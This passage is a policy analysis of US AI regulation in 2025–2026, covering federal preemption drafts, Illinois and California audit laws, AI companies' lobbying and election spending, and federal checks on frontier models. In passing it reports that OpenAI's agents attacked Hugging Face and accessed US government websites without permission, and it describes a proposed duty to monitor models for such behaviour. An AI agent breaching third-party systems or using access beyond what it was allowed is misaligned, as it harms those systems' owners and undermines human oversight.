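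| | May 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years, later cut to five | Three years |
| State laws affected | Most laws on AI models and automated decisions | Laws specifically regulating model development |
| Federal safety duties | None | Published frameworks, audits and whistleblower protection |
| Sponsors | Republicans | Three Republicans and three Democrats |

Obernolte and Trahan argued for this bargain as a way to have one set of AI rules instead of many, and no longer relied on the claim that AI rules help China. Obernolte said a federal framework would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said it would address the dangers without stifling innovation. In their draft, they concede that Congress can impose safety duties on the biggest developers without giving up the AI race.

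### Who would accept the exchange

AI safety groups quickly rejected the terms. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum protections into a federal maximum. Earlier that week, his group had begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he said the federal protections were too weak to justify overriding state laws, and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

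The comparison with child-safety laws is less persuasive here than it was in 2025, because the draft would leave state rules on use and deployment in place. Carson's objection is stronger. AI changes a lot in three years, so a federal standard written in 2026 could be out of date well before states regained the power to improve on it.

The same limit on preemption may matter to unions. Dockworkers opposed the moratorium because it would have stopped states from protecting them against automation, and most laws offering that protection would regulate the use of AI at work. Trahan also presented the draft as protecting workers. In Colorado, labour organizations had helped negotiate a compromise on a state law, but that is different from giving up the state's power to pass one. EPIC, which advocates for consumer privacy, supports states' power to protect their residents.

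Technology companies would get the single national standard that many had requested. OpenAI said it preferred one in December 2025, when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and the draft's duties resemble those it already faces in California. A company that mainly wants fewer duties would gain much less, since the draft adds audits and large daily fines. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general also asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), though wanting federal rules does not commit them to accepting preemption.

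### After the midterm elections

Congress did not take up the exchange before the elections. In late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass by November concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They plan many AI bills for when they take control in January, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

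Those majorities can stop a Republican preemption bill but cannot make law without Republican help. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, ending debate in the Senate will take four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation.

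Trump can therefore demand preemption in exchange for his signature, and Democrats can demand stricter federal duties than Obernolte and Trahan proposed. Such a deal is possible, but Democrats have less reason to hurry because state laws stay in force while Congress negotiates. The party also gained six governorships, giving it 30, and full control of six more state governments. If those states pass their own AI laws, companies will have a stronger case that complying with differing state laws is a burden, but Democrats in Congress would have to give up more of their party's state laws in a deal.

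## Illinois and California add outside audits, 2026

Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors, nearly seven months after Trump's order against state AI laws. Two months later, California agreed to certify AI evaluators and register AI auditors, but did not require frontier developers to use either. In both states, the recorded objections were mostly about missing standards and premature rules, not China. Illinois legislators could also copy most of their bill from laws that the biggest developers had already accepted.

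### Illinois SB 315

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker, also a Democrat, signed it on 6 July. The five senators who voted no were all Republicans (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers, so Republicans could not have stopped the bill, but very few sided with Trump by voting against it.

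The Illinois law has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, so its main duties fall on the same companies. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, requires a yearly outside audit. The auditor must check whether the developer published and followed its safety framework, issued proper transparency reports, sent the state its summaries of internal risk assessments, and avoided misleading statements about risk. The audit does not have to cover the duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections of the act.

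The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can make auditors read the material on its premises and forbid notes or copies.

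The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules, explain it and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

If a developer's framework promised that a safety committee would approve every release, and the company released a model without that approval, the auditor would have to report the lapse. The state attorney general could then seek a penalty, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the act. But if the framework set its danger threshold too high for any model to reach, the auditor could find that the company had complied fully.

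Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged to Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release a risky model. He wants outsiders to assess whether the models themselves are ready for release.

Skipping the audit is also a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek it.

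### The case for and against the Illinois bill

TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The objection has some merit, since the act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has few. Wisor had the opposite complaint, that the auditors' task was too narrow. The act's text supports Wisor's view more, because auditors mostly compare a company's conduct with its own written promises.

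OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told senators in April that the federal government was still well placed to lead on frontier safety, but she saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks" that could create a de facto national direction.

Supporters said relatively little about whether the bill would slow developers. Edly-Allen said it was "not about stopping innovation", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, said that assessing risks and reporting incidents did not burden innovation. Didech argued that the harms were already real, citing what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a city water utility. He compared the bill to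 safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel, which he said let people trust those technologies. The Heritage Foundation had said that such trust would help America beat China, but Didech did not make that claim in his reported remarks.

At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the President should have passed similar legislation but had not because "many are captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". He gave a reason for Illinois to act without waiting for the federal government, but did not answer the claim that state laws help China.

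Trump was the most powerful person to argue that regulation helps China, and he could pressure Illinois but not veto its bill. The vote therefore shows that legislators were willing to ignore this argument, but it is poor evidence that they had considered and rejected it.

The audit's design also gave opponents little basis for arguing that it would help China. The audit takes place once a year rather than before each release, so it does not delay new models. It will take up staff time, and a company may change its procedures after a bad report, but neither is likely to reduce American developers' lead over China by much.

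### California's evaluators and auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, both Democrats. SB 813 had passed the Assembly 67–6 and the Senate 37–0, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 had passed by narrower margins, 60–6 in the Assembly and 29–10 in the Senate, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

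AB 1405 covers auditors, who check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. SB 813 covers evaluators, known in the law as independent verification organizations, which have expertise in assessing the risks of the AI system itself. Anthropic, which supported both bills, described evaluation as a way to "check the homework" of a developer. Evaluation would come closer than auditing to what Wisor wanted in Illinois.

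SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how evaluators can apply for certification and on what grounds they can lose it. The agency must consider their technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling or carrying out audits of compliance with California's AI laws. They may not examine their own earlier work, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their evidence for ten years. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

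Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire anyone. SB 813 expressly states that no company has to hire an evaluator or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | Whether the developer followed its framework and disclosure duties | Whether a company's controls comply with state law | The risks of the AI system itself |
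| Who must hire one | Every large frontier developer, each year | Nobody, unless another law requires an audit | Nobody |
| Who may do the work | Anyone competent with no financial interest in the company | Registered auditors only | Anyone, though the state certifies those that meet its criteria |
| Key date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Register required from 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

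SB 813 does give companies a reason to hire outside auditors voluntarily. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained that this could turn voluntary audits into an expectation. California also requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo outside child-safety audits under SB 1119, which Newsom signed that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

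Evaluators will find it harder to stay independent than auditors who mainly read documents, because testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the credits free. METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. SB 813 lets evaluators accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the agency will have to decide how to treat free computing.

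### What California's legislators removed

SB 813 was a much more ambitious bill when it began in 2025. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models as safe, and certification would have given the developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. McNerney first weakened that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. He removed the defence in January 2026.

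The January version would instead have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. An Assembly committee later estimated that running the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and McNerney removed it in August. The changes to the bill also took away a legal benefit for developers.

Changes to AB 1405 mostly helped auditors. An earlier version would have started the register in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law starts two years later and bans job-seeking only during the audit. It also lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead of some of the new ones.

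The Business Software Alliance raised the objections recorded in the final legislative analyses. It called California's certification scheme premature and doubted it would ensure competent evaluators. It also wanted the state to build on national and international standards, a request that resembles the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but the alliance did not connect it to China. Earlier opponents of SB 813 had included the California Chamber of Commerce, consumer lawyers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. These groups are different enough that one shared objection is unlikely to explain all the cuts.

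Like Pritzker, Senator Jerry McNerney blamed the federal government for leaving the work to the states. He said California was taking the lead because the federal government was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

### Whether the earlier laws made these easier to pass

In Illinois, the evidence that earlier laws helped is strong. Much of the bill repeats definitions and rules from the other two states.

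| Provision in Illinois | Where it already existed |
|---|---|
| Thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | California and New York |
| Catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | California and New York |
| Four kinds of critical safety incident | California and New York |
| Protection for employees who work on safety | California |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | New York |
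| Fines of $1 million, then $3 million | New York |
| Registration of developers and their main owners | New York |
| Yearly outside audit | Neither |

Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that Illinois legislators modelled their bill on the California and New York laws "at the urging of industry lobbyists", to establish a de facto national standard. Sponsors in both of those states had dropped yearly audits before passing their laws. Developers had already accepted almost everything in the Illinois bill except the audits, so its sponsors could concentrate on defending them.

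Copying California's law also had drawbacks. Illinois adopted its narrow list of reportable incidents, most of which require actual harm, and its wording on frameworks, which is looser than New York's. Vague promises are harder to audit, so the looser wording weakens the outside audit requirement, the one major duty that Illinois added.

Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws now form a national standard or a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model for the states, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls it essentially a national framework. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois adds to "an emerging patchwork" of state laws.

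A large developer can meet the main duties of all three states at once, because no state forbids what another requires. It can write one framework detailed enough for New York and use it in all three states, and it can report every incident within 72 hours, which also satisfies California. It will still have to register separately in New York and Illinois, pay fees to both and send reports to three governments. Illinois also bars its own cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

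Matching laws do less to address the complaint about compliance costs. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, but one state's law can change what a company does everywhere. If a developer uses one framework nationwide, an audit required by Illinois will cover that framework. Any state can add duties in the same way, and the largest developers will have to meet them all.

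Illinois also tried to protect its audits from weaker federal rules. The state will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires equivalent outside audits. Congress could still preempt the Illinois act, but a federal agency could not replace it with a reporting rule alone.

The influence of earlier laws is less clear in California. AB 1405 and SB 813 apply to AI in general and do not use the thresholds for frontier models. Assembly staff did cite the draft of the expert report behind SB 53, which had recommended outside audits. Committees held back both bills in 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, and both passed a year later. By then their authors had cut or delayed important provisions, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack cannot explain all of the support for SB 813, which passed the Senate 31–7 in January, six months before it.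 AB 1405 had passed the Assembly 62–4 in 2025, a slightly wider margin than after the attack.

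## How AI companies divided over state laws and elections

In August 2024 most of the large AI developers opposed California's SB 1047. Less than two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois law that will require them to hire outside auditors. The argument that regulation helps China is most persuasive when every company said to be in the race makes it, because the companies know best how much a rule would burden them. By 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was using that argument against state laws on frontier AI that matched one another. Investors and trade groups still argued that such laws would hold American AI back.

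### Where each company stood

The table gives public positions. A dash means that the company took no known position of its own.

| | SB 1047, California 2024 | SB 53, California 2025 | RAISE Act, New York 2025 | SB 315, Illinois 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious approval | Endorsed | Criticized the June bill, supported the rewrite | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not openly oppose, but lobbied against it | Supported the rewrite | Supported |
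| Google | Opposed | — | — | — |
| Meta | Opposed | Did not openly oppose; welcomed it once signed | — | — |
| Microsoft | Opposed | — | — | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticized | Funded a super PAC that opposed it | — |
| Trade groups | Opposed | Mostly opposed, or opposed unless amended | Tech:NYC welcomed the rewrite | Mostly opposed |

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024 and reached opposite conclusions. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the cost of complying, but worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. OpenAI opposed the bill and asked for federal rules.

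Google claimed that SB 1047 would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), which also lists Microsoft as an opponent. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

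The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, argued most directly that regulation would help China. In a letter to Wiener, it said that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and that this was the worst time to add burdens. It also warned that developers could escape SB 1047 by leaving California for other states or countries, including China. But if leaving was that easy, the bill would have driven jobs out of California without slowing American AI by much.

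Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. California had no such law in force at the time, but The Markup noted that three of the top six open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking method Stoica had helped devise.

Some companies and their trade associations took different positions on SB 53. Meta called the signed law a positive step and OpenAI said it was pleased, but the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which count some of these companies as members, had urged Governor Newsom to veto it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). A company can stay on good terms with a governor while its trade association opposes a bill, so the silence of Google and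 Microsoft is weak evidence that they accepted the law.

In New York, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the June version of the RAISE Act was so broad that it might hurt smaller companies. Gounardes replied that he had written the bill so that it would not apply to them, according to *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Field (2025) estimates in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities, later spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against the bill.

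The clearest division was in Illinois. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, while the trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the Chamber of Progress lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners. Partners do not necessarily agree with every position the group takes.

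### Why some developers changed sides

The newer laws required less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and much of what they required was already routine. Anthropic (2025) said in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the same, and also named Meta, Google and OpenAI.

A company that already publishes its safety tests gains if its rivals must do so too. Anthropic argued that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Like the argument about China, this one concerns a race, but between American companies. A rule that binds all of them removes a reason to cut back on safety. The argument does not apply to a Chinese competitor that the rule does not cover.

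OpenAI mainly wanted state laws to be consistent with one another. In August 2025, Lehane (2025) told Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that Chinese companies would benefit from rules that burdened American rivals "with inconsistent standards". Eleven months later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. He listed published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements, and warned states against adding much more.

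OpenAI's Lehane still argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and weaken the country's position abroad. But he treated the duties that the three laws shared as compatible with American leadership.

In August 2026, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to adopt a requirement that no other state had. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI thus accepted the first premise of the argument that regulation helps China, that safety measures can slow American developers, but still asked California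 to require them.

Commercial advantage could explain that request. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company called AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive monitoring could create a "moat" around established developers because newer ones would struggle to pay for it. He added that the protections might still be necessary. How much established developers would benefit would depend on whether California kept its $500 million revenue threshold for the new duty.

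Investors in start-ups have the opposite interest. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 1047's thresholds would soon cover small companies, because the computing power used to train models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 months. SB 53 largely met this objection by limiting most duties to developers with high revenue. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, acknowledged that the law took account of start-ups but said it still risked squeezing them out because it regulated how companies develop AI.

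Meta also softened its tone when a bill exposed it to less liability. It had argued that SB 1047 would make developers stop releasing their models openly, for fear of being held responsible for how other people used them. SB 53 created no such liability, and Meta did not publicly oppose it.

The companies divided less neatly over whether AI was dangerous. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that serious misuse of AI might be one to three years away, while NetChoice answered that nobody had yet used the kind of model at issue to cause mass casualties. But OpenAI said it supported SB 1047's safety goals. OpenAI and Anthropic differed more over who should act. Both thought national security risks belonged in principle with the federal government, but Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time.

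### The charge that Anthropic wants rules for its own benefit

McCune said SB 53 risked "entrenching the biggest players". Anthropic was the only leading developer to endorse the bill before it passed, so the complaint implies that Anthropic backed rules that would protect its own position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to such criticism by praising the bill for treating large and small companies differently. "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition," he told KQED.

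Anthropic stood to gain from SB 53, which required little that the company was not already doing and would hold its rivals to the same practices. Anthropic had also helped shape SB 1047 by proposing amendments.

The evidence that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups is much weaker. SB 53 spares them most of its duties, and Anthropic had criticized New York's bill for the risk to smaller companies. Business groups on the other side asked for more small developers to be covered. According to the analysis for the California State Assembly, CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 53 concentrated on large developers and left out others whose models might be just as dangerous. They had a reasonable point about risk, but covering those developers would have imposed costs on the companies that McCune said he wanted to protect.

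### Leading the Future and its opponents

The dispute moved into elections through Leading the Future, the super PAC network that had said New York's bill would open the door for China to win. Its donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Brockman thus helped fund a network that criticized New York's bill, while OpenAI publicly supported state laws. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs that back industry-friendly politicians, according to *California’s newly signed AI law*, which cites the New York Times.

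Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million and taken part in nearly 30 races by late June 2026. Groups that favour AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million by then, compared with $22 million for the industry's side, according to a Transformer count cited by Fortune (2026). The best known of these groups is Public First Action, to which Anthropic gave $20 million.

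The industry's side had the advantage of more money in reserve, which these totals don't show. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future still had $50 million in cash.

### Alex Bores's run for Congress

Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran in the 23 June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the US House of Representatives. Leading the Future made him its main target. Bores warned that the group's spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

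Federal records show that Leading the Future spent $8.15 million opposing Bores and committees linked to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, 39.1% to 35%.

The result is weak evidence of how voters saw AI regulation. Leading the Future's target lost, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the same bill, the RAISE Act, so a vote for him was not a vote against the law. He was also the chosen successor of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support Lasher.

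Anthropic's side outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one in this race and lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure. Fortune itself concluded from the 35 elections held by then that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110–0 in May, while Leading the Future was campaigning against Bores, so the campaign does not appear to have frightened legislators there. It may still have succeeded in other states if it led legislators to drop bills quietly, which would be harder to detect.

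### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but this was not a clear win for either side's committees. A super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and a national swing of this size would have decided many races even without AI money.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (Hendrix, 2026, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*). Many voters were angry about data centres in their own communities. Because the question combined the two subjects, a voter worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI.

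Pritzker, who had signed the Illinois audit law in July, won a third term. In his victory speech he praised his state's lead on AI regulation and attacked "tech robber barons". Signing the law evidently did not prevent his re-election, though a Democrat in Illinois was unlikely to lose that year. His speech suggests he thought opposing the industry was popular.

### The September calls to slow down

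The developers went further in September 2026 than any state law required. Amodei published an essay asking the AI industry to improve its models more slowly, and promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic. Lau and colleagues report that Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the essay without making similar promises.

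On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents accessed US government websites without permission. Three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

Amodei addressed the whole industry, but none of these promises bound Chinese developers, so a long slowdown could have reduced the American lead. Anthropic still cared about that lead, and in endorsing SB 53 it had asked for national rules that would maintain "America's AI leadership".

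Altman, who asked for government help with coordination that month, had proposed a US-led international forum earlier in the summer. According to Lehane, it would set standards and share AI technology with countries and companies that followed them. Access to American models would be a weaker incentive for China, which has capable developers of its own, than for most other countries.

OpenAI also argued that safety "does not stand in the way of progress" and allows progress to go further. If this were true in the short run, it would rebut the first premise of the race objection, but OpenAI had said in August that its safeguards were delaying research. Safety work may slow a developer this year but prevent a disaster that would stop its work for longer.

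The pledges led four paying users of AI chatbots to file a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. A statute requiring companies to slow down would largely protect them from that accusation. Trump preferred a voluntary accord, which the heads of several AI companies signed at the end of the month.

### Whether the division changed any decision

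Companies clearly influenced the wording of the bills, but it is much harder to show that a division among them changed a vote or a governor's decision to sign.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 over the opposition of most of the industry. Anthropic had given the bill cautious approval, but Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Wiener appealed directly to the major developers to support SB 53, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments and four days before the Assembly voted. The California State Assembly analysis reproduced Anthropic's letter at length, so legislators on the committee could read a frontier developer's assurance that the duties were manageable.

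The votes do not show that the endorsement persuaded anyone. The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May, before the endorsement, and approved the final version by 29–8 after it. The final version imposed more duties than the May bill, which could explain the lost votes.

Newsom may have been more receptive to the companies' objections. He vetoed a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, then signed one that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly fight. Between the two bills, however, Wiener had removed liability and the shutdown duty, so the companies and the governor may have been responding to the same changes. Newsom also signed the second bill against the advice of two trade associations.

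In New York, the developers publicly supported the bill after Hochul rewrote it. She had proposed the changes amid heavy lobbying, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Supporters of the bill also pressured her, including more than 150 parents who signed a letter organized partly by The Tech Oversight Project (2025). The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result because it reduced the patchwork of state laws. The developers' approval shows that the lobbying for a weaker law had worked.

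Illinois offers the best evidence that the division helped a bill pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315 before the final votes, and the bill kept its yearly audits. Their testimony made it hard for trade groups to claim that audits would cripple the leading American developers. It also gave Republicans a way to support the bill without seeming hostile to the industry, though Democrats had enough votes to pass it without them.

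## Federal checks on frontier models in 2026

In June 2026, weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of yearly audits in Illinois, the federal government restricted both companies' newest models. None of the three state laws on frontier AI gives officials that power. The Trump administration had attacked such laws for holding American developers back in a race with the country's adversaries, and it presented its own checks as security measures. Trump himself still raised the same objection to the first check. The checks went ahead because the President and his officials could act without a vote in Congress, which is also why most of them bind no company.

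| Measure | What companies had to do | Legal authority | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Nothing; they may offer the government early access | The President's power to direct agencies | No |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June | Keep foreigners from using them | Export controls | Yes |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, late June | Offer it first to users the government had vetted | A request | No |
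| Accord, 29 September | Set up internal controls and hire outside auditors | A signed promise | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Nothing; officials will report on risks | The President's power to direct agencies | No |
| FTC subpoenas, October | Hand over documents about safety incidents | Consumer protection law | Yes, but only to answer |

### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but called off the signing. He said he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (quoted in Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). White House officials and companies had also worried about the order's effect on innovation, according to the accounting firm EY.

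The revised order he signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days to examine a new model before release, down from 90, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, called this a minor win for the technology industry and thought the order was otherwise much the same as earlier drafts. The objection about the race with China had therefore delayed the order by less than two weeks and shortened the examination period.

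The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

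All of this is voluntary. The order names no statute for compelling developers, and under its terms it authorizes no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". EY reports that several leading developers had already agreed in May to give the Commerce Department early access, so for them the order mostly made an existing practice official. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) said the order would keep the United States the global leader in AI. Officials were thus using the AI race to justify the check, although Trump had cited it twelve days earlier as a reason not to have one.

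### Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, including Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Export rules can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as to customers abroad. A company that cannot check every user's nationality can obey such a ban only by switching the model off for everyone, which may be why Americans lost access too. According to Lawfare, both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

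On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-vetted organizations. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but called its decision the best way to get the model to more people.

OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best models off the market, and refusing might have led to the same treatment.

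### Licensing in practice

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, published *What Should Be Done* on 26 June 2026. It argues that the order actually set up an involuntary licensing system, in which developers need permission before releasing a model. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and the paper cites the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

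The action against Anthropic alone would have been weak evidence of a general policy. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, so the administration might have been punishing one company. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argues that the restriction on GPT-5.6 settled whether Anthropic had been singled out. That restriction makes a general policy more likely, but it does not rule out that the administration acted against Anthropic because of a grudge.

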